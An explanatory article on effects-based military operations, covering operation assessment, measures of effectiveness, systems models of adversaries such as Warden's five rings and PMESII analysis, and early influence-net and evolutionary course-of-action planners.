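# Effects-based operations and measures of effectiveness in military assessment

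## What effects-based operations and operation assessment are

Effects-based operations (EBO) is an approach to military planning that starts with the changes a commander wants in an adversary, or in the setting of a conflict, and works back to the actions that planners expect to cause them. In EBO, an effect is a change in the state or behaviour of a system that results from an action. The approach was mainly American and was most influential from the 1991 Gulf War until 2008, when the US headquarters responsible for putting it into shared military doctrine dropped it.

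Operation assessment is the continuous process of judging whether an operation is achieving its objectives. A staff can assess any operation, whether or not it was planned around effects, but EBO made assessment harder and more important. A commander who wants a bridge destroyed can check a photograph of it. If the aim is to make the enemy's army arrive late or its general lose his nerve, the staff needs another kind of evidence and has to decide beforehand what that evidence would be.

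### From end state to indicator

Military staffs arrange their aims in a hierarchy. The end state, at the top, is the set of conditions the commander wants when the operation is over. Objectives are goals that serve the end state. Effects sit below objectives, and tasks, which are actions a commander assigns to units, sit below effects. An indicator is an item of information that helps show whether a unit has done its task or an effect has come about.

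In a hypothetical case, an army has crossed a border and is advancing on a port, supported by ground-attack aircraft from a single airfield behind the front. The defenders' end state is a restored border, with the port still under their government's control. One objective is to halt the advance before it reaches the port. The planners believe the advance depends on air support, so the effect they want is that enemy aircraft can no longer support the ground attack. They task an air unit with cratering the runway and returning whenever repair crews fill the holes. As indicators, the staff choose the number and position of craters in overhead images and the daily number of enemy attack flights over the front. The crater count is a measure of performance (MOP), since it is evidence of how well the unit carried out its task, while the flight count is a measure of effectiveness (MOE), since it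 is evidence of whether the enemy's system has changed.

Each link in this chain can fail by itself. The unit may complete its task of cratering the runway but produce no effect, because the aircraft fly from a stretch of motorway instead. Or the aircraft may stay on the ground, as intended, but the army advances anyway because it never needed them much. The effect is then real, but the planners were wrong about what it would achieve. The advance may also stop that same week because the army has run out of fuel. This case is the hardest for a staff to learn from, because every indicator looks good even though the bombing had little to do with the result.

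In *Operation Assessment* (2026), the Air Land Sea Space Application Center (ALSSA), which writes manuals that the US services share, describes how to work down the chain from outcomes to indicators. Assessors first ask whether the desired outcome is specific enough to guide subordinate units, and break it up until it is. Next they list the questions a unit must answer to know it is achieving the outcome, and only then do they look for observations that would answer them. ALSSA warns that people who jump straight to the indicators end up with a long, unfocused list and lose track of how its items relate to one another. In the airfield case, the question would be whether the enemy can still put attack aircraft over the front, which a crater count does not answer.

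### Davis's definition, and what was new

By 2001 "effects-based operations" (EBO) had become a common term among American officers, but it had no settled meaning. Paul Davis, an analyst at RAND, a non-profit research institution that works for the US Defense Department, offered a working definition in *Effects-Based Operations* (Davis, 2001). He defined EBO as operations that planners conceive in a systems framework that considers "the full range of direct, indirect, and cascading effects". Military, diplomatic, psychological and economic instruments may all produce such effects, with different degrees of probability.

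"Systems framework" means that planners treat the adversary as a set of connected parts, which in practice they mapped, and ask what happens to the rest when one part breaks. At the airfield, the direct effect is broken concrete and the indirect effect is grounded aircraft. The cascading effects might be that a ground commander without air cover halts for two days, and a government then takes the halt as a reason to negotiate. Most of the definition records existing usage, but the emphasis on probability was Davis's own. He thought that enthusiasts and sceptics misunderstood each other, and that stating the odds explicitly would show how much they agreed on. It also lets colleagues dispute a specific estimate, such as a planner's one-in-five chance of negotiations.

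To show that the idea was not mystical, Davis listed effects that commanders had sought or obtained in real wars. Some were physical, such as the Allied goal in the Second World War of killing most of the German air force's pilots, which would limit that force even if it had plenty of aircraft and fuel. Others involved behaviour. In 1991, amphibious forces waited off the coast to confuse and divert Iraqi commanders. In the same war, much of Iraq's air force fled to Iran, which kept the aircraft safe but also took them out of the fighting. This is close to the effect in the airfield example, but it resulted from an enemy decision rather than a damaged runway.

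Davis acknowledged that "good commanders have always kept their mind on objectives and related effects", but argued that analysts had not. The models in routine use at the time represented military forces, equipment and some infrastructure. They went slightly beyond head-on attrition but included almost nothing about what enemy soldiers, leaders or populations might think and do. Even models that counted damaged power stations were usually weak on how the damage affected people. On this reading, the novelty of effects-based operations lay less in command than in the attempt to plan and analyse systematically what gifted commanders had done by intuition.

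Advocates inside the Air Force made a similar case. In *Thinking Effects*, Mann, Endersby and Searle (2002) granted that US forces had always had certain effects in mind, but complained that commanders often pursued an objective without working out which effects would achieve it, and paid little attention to the other effects of their actions. The existing method, which they called objectives-based, ran from strategy down to task. They wanted planners to add the causal links by stating explicitly why a proposed action should create the desired effect and why that effect should serve the objective. They presented this as a refinement of existing doctrine, and said that attrition, manoeuvre and the other familiar forms of warfare would continue.

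That claim is modest and hard to dispute, since a planner who writes an assumption down lets other people check it. Some proponents claimed much more. They talked of collapsing an enemy's will, or of defeating his strategy rather than his armies, as though destruction and the seizure of ground had become incidental. Davis disagreed. He cited the critics' point that bombing meant to break civilian morale had often hardened it, as in Nazi Germany. He also noted that the shock which brought down France in 1940 came in large part from battlefield defeats that killed people and took territory. He called attrition versus effects a false dichotomy, and argued that EBO should expand on older methods without replacing them. Even the modest version is useful only if planners can get the causal links roughly right. Davis most doubted that they could when the intended effects were on the minds of enemy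 leaders and populations, which is where enthusiasts had the highest hopes.

### What assessment is for, and who does it

ALSSA justifies assessment by its use in decisions, because a report of what happened has little value unless somebody can act on it. Assessors should find out how the environment has changed, how well the force's activities are serving its objectives, and why those activities worked or failed. They must also say whether the changes call for a different operation, what risks and opportunities lie ahead, and what the commander should do. Explaining why activities worked or failed is by far the hardest of these tasks. ALSSA leaves it largely to professional military judgement, but warns about bias and suggests that staffs use a "theory of change", a statement of why the actions should lead to the outcome. Mann and colleagues wanted something very similar from planners in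 2002.

In a 2020 paper, the staff of the Joint Chiefs of Staff described three levels of assessment. Task assessment is about "doing things right", assessment of the environment is about "doing the right things", and campaign assessment, which belongs to higher headquarters, is about whether the force is accomplishing its mission. In the airfield example, these correspond to whether the pilots hit the runway, whether hitting it kept the aircraft away from the front, and whether the port is safe. Battle damage assessment is narrower. It estimates physical and functional damage to a target, so a commander can learn a lot from it about the runway but very little about the port.

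Most people who assess operations are not specialists. The commander decides what matters and how to receive the results, and staff officers for intelligence, operations, logistics and other functions assess their own areas as part of their normal duties. Many headquarters add an assessment cell to write the assessment plan and run the process. A working group with members from across the staff then checks the findings and recommendations. The cell has no fixed size and can be small. II Marine Expeditionary Force, a large Marine Corps formation, ran its cell with three full-time assessors in a 2017 exercise.

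Assessors start work when the planners do, so they can also catch problems in the plan. ALSSA observes that if nobody can work out how to assess an outcome, subordinate headquarters will probably have trouble planning for it too. Once the operation is under way, the staff collects and analyses information and reports to the commander with recommendations. The commander then decides whether to change the plan, and the cycle repeats. When time is very short, the assessment may consist only of the commander's personal judgement.

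### From operations research to the manual of 2026

*Are We Winning?*, by Mushen and Schroden (2014) of the research organisation CNA, traces operation assessment back to the Second World War, when American forces began to put serious resources into operations research, the use of scientific and statistical methods on military problems. In Vietnam, the United States made its first attempt at a systematic process for measuring progress against an insurgency. Robert McNamara, who became Secretary of Defense in 1961 after running the Ford Motor Company, wanted figures, and he received counts of enemy dead and monthly survey scores for between 11,000 and 13,000 hamlets. By the end of the war, policymakers and defence leaders had dismissed the process as useless.

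Interest then lapsed for the rest of the Cold War. The Pentagon focused its analysis on comparing American forces with Soviet ones, and had no large war of its own to assess. Mushen and Schroden see a general pattern here, in which demand for assessments rises as progress gets harder to see. That seems right, and it is uncomfortable for assessors, because their customers most want numbers in the wars that are hardest to measure.

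EBO grew out of a different reaction to Vietnam, which Davis describes as a revolt by young Air Force officers appalled at the waste of airpower there. By the 1991 Gulf War they held senior posts, and they sought to disrupt Iraqi systems such as air defence and electricity. Their success gave the idea its prestige. The war was a weaker test than it looked, however, because, as Davis notes, American forces had the resources to attack virtually every target. The planners therefore seldom had to find out whether choosing targets by effect worked better than choosing them another way.

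US Joint Forces Command took up the idea. In American usage, "joint" means across the separate services, and the command was founded in 1999 to get those services to work together more closely, according to its closing notice, preserved in Small Wars Journal's *US Joint Forces Command Formally Disestablished* (2011). It was a four-star command, the highest peacetime level, responsible for joint training and doctrine. In 2000 and 2001 its experiments focused on rapid, decisive operations and related ideas, and a project for its commander and its director of experimentation helped to prompt Davis's study. The command later brought EBO into joint doctrine. In 2008 its commander, General James Mattis, ordered it to stop using and promoting the concept.

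The command itself closed three years later, with no obvious connection to EBO. Defense Secretary Robert Gates argued that the services had gained enough experience of working together in Iraq, Afghanistan and elsewhere that they no longer needed a separate headquarters for it, according to DVIDS's *Joint Forces Command Transfers More Functions* (2011). President Obama approved the closure on 6 January 2011, and the command furled its colours in Suffolk, Virginia, on 4 August. Defense One's *Its work done, JFCOM marches into history* (2011) reported the ceremony as marking the completion of the command's job.

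Much of the vocabulary is still in use. On 10 April 2026, ALSSA issued its current assessment manual for the Army, Marine Corps, Navy, Air Force and Space Force, replacing the February 2020 edition. Under the manual, staffs are to link objectives, desired effects and tasks to observable indicators. A new appendix covers measures of performance and measures of effectiveness.

A machine planner is software that generates, searches or ranks courses of action, the candidate plans that a staff compares. It does this using a score that has to stand in for the outcome its users want. Can the kinds of indicators that staffs have relied on since Vietnam reliably stand in for that outcome when a program is searching for the plan that scores highest?

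## Modelling the adversary as a system

Planners who start with the change they want in the enemy and work backwards need a model of how the enemy works. In effects-based planning, that model was usually a network. Its nodes were people, places and things that an attacker could act on, and its links were the relationships through which one node affected another, such as a pipeline, a chain of command or a marriage. Planners searched the network for critical nodes, whose loss would hurt the enemy far out of proportion to the attacker's effort.

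### One critical node

Suppose the aircraft at the same enemy airfield behind the front make 40 attack flights a day and burn 5 tonnes of fuel on each, so the airfield needs 200 tonnes a day. Two refineries can each send it up to 150 tonnes a day by rail, and both lines pass through a single junction. An analyst could work this out from overhead images, railway maps and the fuel consumption of the aircraft.

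To find the critical node, the analyst removes one node at a time and calculates how much fuel still reaches the airfield. Without one refinery, the other still delivers 150 tonnes a day, enough for 30 flights, but no fuel arrives without the junction. Losing the junction therefore cuts the supply by 200 tonnes a day, compared with only 50 for either refinery, so the planners bomb the junction.

But the airfield has 1,600 tonnes in its tanks, and railway crews can reopen the junction in six days. The shortage of fuel, in tonnes, is then

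(daily need − daily supply by other routes) × days until repair − stock,

or zero if that comes out negative. Here it does. Six days of flying take 1,200 tonnes and leave 400 in the tanks, so the bombers hit their target and the enemy does not cancel a single flight. If they return on the day the junction reopens, the 400 tonnes last two days and the enemy loses 160 flights before the trains run again. Now suppose the enemy also finds lorries that can bring in 80 tonnes a day by road. The tanks then drain at only 120 tonnes a day, and the airfield can sit through two closures in a row without losing a flight.

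The rail map is the same in all these cases, but the junction's importance depends on what the enemy has stored, what he can use instead, how fast he repairs the damage and how often the attackers return. The attackers control only the last of these, and the enemy has good reason to improve the other three once he learns from the first bombs what the attackers are targeting.

### The industrial web and German ball bearings

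In the 1930s, instructors at the US Air Corps Tactical School taught that the plants and services of a modern industrial economy were so interdependent that losing a few vital ones would stop the rest. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, a wartime government inquiry, reported in its September 1945 summary report on Europe that when the United States joined the war there, its Army Air Forces were convinced that they would achieve most by bombing particular industries and services, and that bombers had to attack by day to hit them. The survey's staff had followed the armies into Germany, inspected several hundred plants, cities and areas, and questioned nearly all the surviving leaders.

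Ball bearings looked like an ideal node because the planners assumed that German war production could not do without them, and the survey's staff later agreed. Plants around one town, Schweinfurt, made about half the output. On 17 August 1943, 200 bombers severely damaged those plants, and their output in September was 35 per cent of its level before the raid. If factories elsewhere kept up their pace, Germany still had about two-thirds of its supply of bearings. The attackers lost 36 aircraft. On 14 October they sent 228 bombers and lost 62, more than a quarter, after German fighters caught them beyond the range of their escorts. No air force could go on losing aircraft at that rate, and the next attack on Schweinfurt came four months later.

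In that time the Germans gave one official unlimited priority to requisition men and materials, and began to disperse the industry. The raids had wrecked buildings far more than the machine tools inside them, which made repair quicker. Engineers redesigned equipment to take other types of bearing, and factories drew on large stocks. Despite further attacks, production was back at its old level by the autumn of 1944. The survey found no evidence that the attacks had "any measurable effect on essential war production". John Kenneth Galbraith, the economist who had directed the survey's work on overall effects, called such attacks "sadly useless" decades later in an essay in Outlook India.

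Much of this resilience came from slack. Through most of the war German industry had more machinery than it used, much of it ran for a single shift a day, and traders and households held large inventories. A planner who assumed that a country at war runs at full capacity would have missed this slack. The aircraft industry had spare capacity too. In the last week of February 1944, bombers dropped 3,636 tons on its plants, yet the German air force accepted more aircraft in March than in January. The raids had prompted the Germans to transfer aircraft production from the air force, which had run it inefficiently, to the armaments ministry. The air force later collapsed largely because American escort fighters shot down its aircraft and experienced pilots, whereas the factory raids had been meant to defeat it by cutting production.

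The ball-bearing raids were a weak test of the industrial web theory. They used half of one per cent of the tonnage dropped in the air war, with a four-month gap in the middle, and over the whole war only about a fifth of the bombs aimed at precision targets fell within 1,000 feet of the aiming point. The campaign against oil, which began in earnest in 1944, was a better test, and the results fit the theory much better. Germany made its aviation fuel in 13 main synthetic plants, which were too large to break up and disperse easily. Monthly output fell from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 in September, and within about six months the armed forces had practically exhausted their stocks. Up to 350,000 men worked on repairs and new construction, but each time they got a plant running, the bombers returned. It took 22 attacks and most of a year to hold Leuna, the largest plant, to an average of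 9 per cent of capacity.

The damage also spread along the links between industries, much as the Tactical School had taught. The oil plants were the main producers of synthetic nitrogen, which is used in both fertiliser and explosives. The Germans first cut the farmers' share, and when they could cut no more, they began adding rock salt to the explosive in their shells to make it last. So the idea of a critical node was sound enough. But bearings and oil were both essential to the war, and a map of dependencies would have marked both as critical. The results differed because of stocks, substitutes, repair and whether the bombers kept coming back.

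### Warden's five rings

Half a century later, John Warden, an Air Force colonel whose ideas lay behind the first plan for the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, argued in *The Enemy as a System* (Warden, 1995) that every organisation able to act on its own has the same five parts. He drew them as concentric rings, with leadership at the centre, followed by organic essentials, infrastructure, population and fielded military forces. Organic essentials are the inputs that the system cannot survive without and the facilities that convert them, which for a modern state are chiefly electricity and oil. Warden applied the same model to a human body, where white blood cells are the fighting forces, and to a drug cartel. Each part has five rings of its own, so a planner can begin with the whole country and then examine any part in more detail.

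Warden's rings decrease in importance from the centre outwards, while the number of targets mostly rises, from one or two leaders to a few dozen essential facilities and then to a whole population. Armies come last because, in his view, they exist only to protect their own side's inner rings or threaten the enemy's. He expressed the outcome of war as the physical side multiplied by morale. He considered morale unpredictable but the physical side, in theory, "perfectly knowable and predictable", so he argued that attackers should drive the physical side towards zero, where even the best morale would achieve little.

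Warden estimated that a state has a few hundred vital targets with perhaps ten aiming points each. An attacker who hits one or two a day gives the enemy time to disperse, strengthen his defences and concentrate his repair crews. Warden therefore proposed parallel attack, in which a large share of the targets are hit almost simultaneously. In the fuel example, the bombers would hit the junction, the road, the refineries and the storage tanks on one night. This is a serious answer to the problems seen at Schweinfurt. Warden also answered the record of the Second World War by pointing out that more than half the bombs of that time missed by well over a thousand yards, whereas most of those aimed at Iraqi oil and electricity targets fell within a few feet. Greater accuracy makes damage more likely, but it does not by itself prevent the enemy from using stocks or substitutes. Parallel attack can,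 provided the attackers know about the road and the tanks beforehand.

Warden's theory also depends on predicting human behaviour in its last step. He wanted to aim at physical things because people are unpredictable, but he held that the essence of war is pressure on the enemy's command, and he expected most states to make concessions if they lost their electricity, unless the stakes were very high. His fallback was strategic paralysis, which makes the enemy physically unable to resist, whatever he thinks, but requires the bombers to achieve far more. He conceded that the rings might be less useful against a whole people defending itself with whatever is available.

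According to a critique in War on the Rocks, a defence journal, the five rings drew the Air Force towards a single decisive blow and away from long interdiction campaigns, which wear down an enemy's supplies and movement. The year spent on Leuna is some evidence for this criticism.

David Deptula, a protégé of Warden's who helped to plan the 1991 air campaign and later became a general, changed the planners' question from how many bombs would destroy each target to how few would stop it from working. Dick (2010), in *Effects-Based Operations: Useful or Useless*, quotes him as basing parallel war on "achieving specific effects, not absolute destruction of target lists". An air-defence bunker is useless to the enemy if its power fails or its operators dare not go in. The bombs saved there can go to other targets, which helps make it possible to strike so many at once. However, the operators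 may come back, and a photograph of an intact bunker will not show whether they have.

### System-of-systems analysis

Warden's model covered mostly physical things, and Joint Forces Command wanted one that also covered politics, money and opinion. Admiral (2005), an Army major whose staff-college thesis supported effects-based operations, quotes the command's definition of a system of systems. It is a grouping of resources, methods and procedures that work together, through interaction or interdependence, to perform specific functions. The definition was deliberately broad enough to fit a government, a power company or a church. System-of-systems analysis (SoSA) divided an adversary into six such systems: political, military, economic, social, infrastructure and information (PMESII).

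Analysts began by gathering what they could about a possible opponent, ideally long before a crisis. At this stage Mann and colleagues wanted them to ask which effects would suit the circumstances, how US forces might achieve them and what indicators would reveal them. The SoSA analysts sorted the material into the six systems, marked the nodes in each and drew the links within and between systems. Then they picked out the nodes that seemed to hold a system together or to offer a way into it. Operational net assessment (ONA), the command's process and database for using these maps, paired the nodes with possible diplomatic, informational, military or economic actions and the effects analysts expected from each.

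In the fuel example, the junction and refineries belong to the infrastructure system and the state oil company to the economic one. Suppose the company's director is the president's brother-in-law. The map now has a link from the economic system to the political one, and a planner who wants the army to stop can consider freezing the director's foreign bank accounts as well as bombing the railway. SoSA's main attraction was that it could bring up options like the bank accounts, which a staff of soldiers might otherwise never have considered.

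The new links have no units. A railway carries a known number of tonnes a day, so an analyst can delete a junction and recalculate. Analysts can't do the same for the link between the director and the president, because nobody can say how much of anything passes between them. They can count a person's links instead, but a man with thirty acquaintances may matter less than a man who knows only the president. In practice they have to judge which nodes are critical, and it is easy to forget which parts of the drawing rest on measurement because railways and families look the same in it. Estimating the probability that pressure on the director would move the president is a further problem. Davis had doubts about predicting what leaders would do, but he noted that another US organisation, the Joint Warfare Analysis Center, had shown that with enough effort analysts could capture many effects of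 attacks on infrastructure.

### Enemies that change, and centres of gravity

Davis defined terms that describe what the Germans did after Schweinfurt. He called a target system open if it can effectively draw on outside resources to change, and closed if it cannot. He also distinguished programmed adaptation, in which people switch to an alternative prepared earlier, from creative adaptation, in which they devise something new. At the airfield, switching to a reserve tank under a written plan is programmed adaptation. A transport officer who commandeers farm lorries that no analyst had counted is adapting creatively. If a neighbouring country starts sending fuel across the border, the system is open.

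These distinctions limit what a map can contain. An analyst could in principle find the reserve tank and the written plan, because both exist before the attack, but the farm lorries become a fuel route only when somebody needs one. With an open system, the analyst also has to decide where the map should end, since the neighbour has suppliers and bankers of its own. Germany in 1943 was adapting creatively, and it was also fairly open, because it could draw on the factories and workers of occupied Europe.

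Davis thought many wars might offer no vulnerable centre to attack. Much of North Korea's support came from abroad, out of reach of attacks on its own industry. Iraq had put so many supplies in forward areas before the 1991 war that strikes on its logistics would have achieved relatively little. He expected future opponents to spread out their supplies and command systems, leaving even fewer vulnerabilities.

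Davis was more critical of the term "centre of gravity", which soldiers took from Clausewitz and used for whatever an enemy's strength depends on. He observed that in discussion people seemed to mean the thing that would bring the adversary down if successfully attacked. That definition makes the theory impossible to disprove, because planners can say they found the centre of gravity if the enemy collapses and that it was somewhere else if he fights on. The claim about the junction in the fuel example can be disproved, because the analyst states beforehand how many tonnes will stop arriving. Davis also noticed that when someone pointed out that a dispersed enemy might have no critical nodes, the answer tended to be that the enemy's centre of gravity was his will and cohesion. Davis thought the metaphor had failed by then, and that it would be better to talk directly about attacking will and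 cohesion.

### What the mapmakers would have to know

In *Organizing for Effect* (2002), Foster, an Air Force major who thought effects-based operations promising, wrote that the concept assumed a deep understanding of the adversary's culture and sources of power, the ability to predict the adversary's response to every instrument the United States might use, and assessment of the results precise enough to plan the next move. He also reproduced the hypothesis that Joint Forces Command set out to test in its experiments. It held that if planners can anticipate "with any degree of certainty" how an intelligent adversary will act and react, and can plan and adapt in terms of effects, then they can find the most effective course of action. Few would dispute that conclusion if the first condition were met. Foster judged that the intelligence agencies would have to streamline their work before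 they could supply the necessary understanding of the adversary.

The record Davis had compiled a year earlier suggests that streamlining would not have been enough. He listed major failures of strategic intelligence over sixty years and remarked that they had not happened for lack of effort or resources. Until after the 1991 war, the United States did not know the extent of Saddam Hussein's programme for weapons of mass destruction, so whole parts of the Iraqi system were missing from any map planners could have drawn. In other cases, experts knew about the node but misread it. They expected the Shah of Iran to hold on to power by force. In 1999, by most accounts, the NATO governments almost unanimously expected the Serbian leader Slobodan Milosevic to give in as soon as the bombing started.

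Supporters of SoSA responded by proposing a more modest use for it. Dick, a naval officer writing two years after Joint Forces Command had dropped the method, admitted that programmers had failed to produce adequate prediction models. He proposed keeping the systems analysis under the name "Consequence Identification". Staffs would use the map to trace and list the good and bad consequences that an action could plausibly have, instead of predicting what it would do. His example was the American invasion of Panama in 1989, for which the fighting and the restoration of the country were planned separately. He argued that planners who knew something of how Panama had been governed would have seen that suddenly removing General Manuel Noriega would leave a power vacuum and lawlessness.

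They might well have, but it is not clear that they needed a network to do it. One person who knew Panama well could have told them. The network would have given the two groups of planners a shared picture, which is useful but much less than the command had hoped for. Milan Vego, a professor at the Naval War College whom Dick quotes, thought that friction, uncertainty and the unpredictability of people made the effects-based approach largely irrelevant. His view is too strong for oil plants and railway junctions, but closer to the truth for people, such as a president and his brother-in-law. The foreword to English and Coombs (2008), *Effects-Based Approaches to Operations*, a Canadian collection, reports a related complaint from sceptics that military planners had long known they should find the key nodes but still could not predict several effects that set one another off.

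Chinese military writers have also found the model attractive. Jeffrey Engstrom's RAND study, *Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare* (2018), describes Chinese military writing that treats modern war as a contest between opposing "operational systems", with linked parts for command, strike, reconnaissance, information warfare and support. In this view, a side wins by striking the key nodes of the other's system and the flow of information between them, which paralyses it. The US Defense Department's 2022 report on Chinese military power describes a newer concept, multi-domain precision warfare, in which Chinese forces would use big data and artificial intelligence to quickly find the key vulnerabilities in the American system and strike them. The target here is a networked military force, which is easier to map than a society, although its operators can adapt as creatively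 as the Germans did.

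## Predicting which actions produce which effects

A map of the adversary shows what depends on what, but a planner choosing between bombing a railway junction and freezing a bank account also needs to know how likely each action is to produce the effect he wants. Between about 1995 and 2010, American analysts tried to compute those odds by turning experts' opinions about causes into probabilities. Some also wrote early machine planners, programs that searched for the plan with the best score.

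### The odds of a long chain

In the airfield case, the planners hope that bombs will close the railway junction, the airfield will then run short of fuel, the ground commander will halt without air cover, his government will see the halt as a defeat, and it will therefore negotiate. If each of these five steps has a probability of 0.8 once the step before it has happened, the probability that all five happen is 0.8⁵, or 0.33. A planner who is fairly confident of every step should therefore still expect the plan to fail. At 0.7 a step, the probability is 0.17, so a difference in confidence that the planner could hardly justify cuts the chance of success by about half.

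A second chain can help. Suppose the planners also freeze the oil director's foreign accounts, hoping that five more steps, each with a probability of 0.8, will lead his brother-in-law, the president, to negotiate. If the two chains are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.33)², or 0.55. But both chains end with the president deciding to negotiate. If they share that step and are otherwise independent, the probability is 0.52, still well above the 0.33 for one chain. In the extreme case, where whatever breaks one chain also breaks the other, the second chain adds nothing and the probability stays at 0.33. If the planners have misread the president, and the true probability of the shared last step is 0.2, the probability of success falls from 0.52 to 0.13, and no number of extra chains ending in that step can raise it above 0.2.

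### Influence nets

An influence net combines many such chains in one diagram. Unlike the nodes of a system map, each node is a proposition, such as "the government believes it can still win", with a probability attached. Each arrow runs from a possible cause to a possible result. Wagenhals and Levis (2002), in *Modeling Support of Effects-Based Operations in War Games*, describe how their team at George Mason University built these nets. Analysts start from the enemy decision they want or fear, ask which beliefs would affect it, and work back to actions their own side could take. For each arrow, experts estimate how strongly the cause would influence the result if the cause were true, and how strongly if it were false, each as a number between −1 and 1. A positive number means the result becomes more likely, and a negative one means it becomes less likely. The experts also give each result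 a baseline, which is its probability before accounting for these influences.

An algorithm called CAST, for "causal strength", converts the numbers into conditional probabilities. Zaidi, Levis and Papantoni-Kazakos (2009), in *On Extending Temporal Models in Timed Influence Networks*, set out the formula. Take all the promoting influences, subtract each from 1 and multiply the results together to get P. Do the same with the sizes of the inhibiting influences to get N. If there are none of one kind, its product is 1. Then

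combined influence = (N − P) ÷ (the larger of N and P).

A positive combined influence raises the probability from its baseline toward 1, and a negative one lowers it toward 0. The size of the influence is the fraction of that distance the probability moves.

Suppose the proposition is "the government decides to negotiate", with a baseline probability of 0.3. An expert gives "the airfield is out of fuel" an influence of +0.5 and "a neighbouring country is promising help" an influence of −0.4. If both are true, P is 0.5 and N is 0.6. The combined influence is 0.1 ÷ 0.6, or 0.17, and the probability rises to 0.42. If the expert had instead given the fuel shortage +0.3, the combined influence would have been −0.14 and the probability would have fallen to 0.26. Few experts could explain why they chose 0.5 over 0.3, but in this example that choice determines whether the probability of negotiation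 rises or falls from the baseline.

Influence nets are attractive because they need few numbers. With six possible causes, a full table of conditional probabilities needs 64 entries, one for each combination of true and false. An influence net needs only 13 numbers, two for each cause and one baseline. But it assumes that the causes act independently, so it is poor at representing two actions that work only in combination, such as a threat and the arrival of the forces that make it believable. Zaidi and colleagues see another advantage in that influence nets don't need the large samples of data from which other probabilistic networks get their numbers. Analysts could therefore model a foreign leader, for whom no such sample exists, but without one they also lacked the usual means of finding out that a number was wrong.

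The first influence nets did not represent time. Wagenhals (1998) described a way to convert one into an executable model, so that analysts could compare different sequences and timings of the same actions. In these timed influence nets, each arrow has a delay, and probabilities change as information about an action passes through the diagram. The output is a probability profile for each effect, a curve showing its probability over time. In one example from Wagenhals and Levis, an invader has weapons of mass destruction. Under one plan, the probability that he uses them falls, then rises for a while before dropping to a very low level. A net without timing would have shown only the low final probability. Analysts can look for a schedule that removes the dangerous period, though the delays are usually expert guesses as well.

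### The Global war games

The Naval War College tried the George Mason software, called CAESAR II/EB, in its Global war games of 2000 and 2001. In the months before the 2001 game, the team built four large models of the battle plan, each of which took three to five days to build and analyse. The plan sought six effects, the first of which was that the fictional adversary, Red, would decide against further aggression. In the model, the probability of this effect was 0.25 at the start. It rose to 0.48 if the coalition used only information operations, meaning messages designed to change what Red believed, and to 0.87 if the coalition also used all the other actions in the plan, including sanctions, United Nations resolutions and moving forces into the region. In the timed version, with information operations on days 3, 8 and 12, the probability did not reach 0.48 until day 25.

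During the game, the team worked in a cell of specialists who advised the task force commander on how Red might react. The cell's leader described the urgent problems at 8 a.m. The team then questioned the specialists, built or adapted a net, and had the results on the game's website by 1:30 p.m. The team produced six models this way.

Wagenhals and Levis concluded that the games had verified the value of their approach. The games showed that a practised team can build a net in a morning, and they reported that the models helped planners better understand how separate actions were supposed to add up. It is unclear whether 0.87 was a good estimate, because they did not compare it with what the Red players decided, and the team had too few people to update the planning models during the game. One game could not have settled the question anyway, since Red could have decided to stop whether the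 probability was 0.87 or 0.48. They were also unsure whether the results always reached the decision makers who could have used them best. Most officers did not yet ask for this kind of assessment, and the cell leader's direct advice had more influence.

### Searching for the best plan

Users of influence nets originally chose actions by switching them on and off by hand and watching what happened. *On Finding Effective Courses of Action in a Complex Situation* (Haider and Levis, 2005) automated this with an evolutionary algorithm. Each candidate plan lists whether each action happens and when. The program starts with a few random plans, scores them, makes new ones by altering and recombining the old, and keeps those that score well. The score depends on the probability of the desired effect over time. A user can reward the highest peak, the earliest peak, a high probability during a chosen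 period, the largest area under the curve, or a mix of these with weights the user sets.

Haider and Levis first tried the program on a net with two actions and ten possible times for each, which gives 400 combinations. They plotted the scores for the plans that used both actions and could see that the program had ended up in the right region. Their larger test modelled an employee who might turn against his organisation, and the desired effect was that he should lack the resolve to attack. This model had ten events with 20 possible times each, or about 10¹⁶ combinations, of which the program scored a few hundred.

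Six of the ten events were moves by the insider or by the adversary who might recruit him, and the program could choose these as well as the security manager's moves. In its highest-scoring plan, the manager starts monitoring at time 2 and reduces the insider's privileges at time 9, while the insider does not become discontented with his employer, does no planning and never tests an attack. The plan therefore depends on behavior the manager does not control. The software allowed users to fix events, and in a later run Haider and Levis specified that the insider would probe the system at time 6, but the program could still choose the enemy moves they had not fixed. Software for planning against an opponent should choose moves only for its own side and treat the opponent's moves as outside its control.

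The ranking of plans also depended on how they were scored. The plan that ranked first by area under the curve over all 25 time units was worse than the runner-up between times 2 and 11. When Haider and Levis scored plans only on times 3 to 12, the program returned different ones. The leading plans were nearly tied in both runs, and Haider and Levis sensibly recommended showing several to the decision maker, who could weigh whatever the model had left out.

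Haider and Levis (2007), in *Effective Course-of-Action Determination to Achieve Desired Effects*, presented the search as a replacement for manual trial and error, which they called labour intensive. The search does save labour, but the score is still a probability computed from the experts' numbers, so a better search can only find a plan that scores higher on those numbers and can't detect errors in them.

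### Simulating a whole adversary

*Course of Action Analysis within an Effects-Based Operational Context* (Senglaub, 2001), from Sandia National Laboratories, presents a design for a planner that would take in a commander's objectives, intelligence about the enemy, the available combat options and the rules of engagement. It would then produce sequences of actions to move both sides from their present state to the desired one. An evolutionary search would propose the plans, and existing combat simulations would score them. A separate model would represent the enemy's doctrine, state of mind and ability to learn, so that the search could not choose the enemy's moves.

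Senglaub used a simple game to illustrate the need for an enemy who learns. An attacker and a defender each repeatedly choose one of ten numbers and adjust to the results. For the first 200 rounds, the defender could not learn, and the attacker settled quickly towards number 8. Once the defender began to learn, the attacker shifted towards 1 and 4. A plan tuned against a passive enemy may therefore be wrong for one who reacts. Another demonstration used a small probabilistic network and random data to estimate the likelihood of different ambush tactics. These examples explained the design but did not show that it could forecast what a real adversary would do.

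Senglaub also regarded combat as chaotic in the mathematical sense, which means that a small difference in starting conditions grows exponentially:

difference at time t ≈ starting difference × e^(λt)

Here λ measures how fast the system magnifies differences. Senglaub saw this magnification as an opportunity to get large effects from small attacks. If a power grid is running near its limit, for example, an attack on one small switching station might overload circuit after circuit until a shipping lock loses power. But errors grow by the same rule. If differences double every day, intelligence that is ten times as accurate extends a useful forecast by only a little over three days. Senglaub therefore proposed collecting intelligence throughout the operation, comparing it with the expected course of events and adjusting the tactics.

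He proposed linked differential equations to describe the adversary as a whole, with variables for production, transport, money, social conditions and the leaders' state of mind. System-dynamics models apply the same idea by representing a society as stocks, such as the number of insurgents, and flows that raise or lower them, such as recruitment and capture. A flow may depend on other stocks, so the models can include feedback between the six PMESII systems that Joint Forces Command wanted to map.

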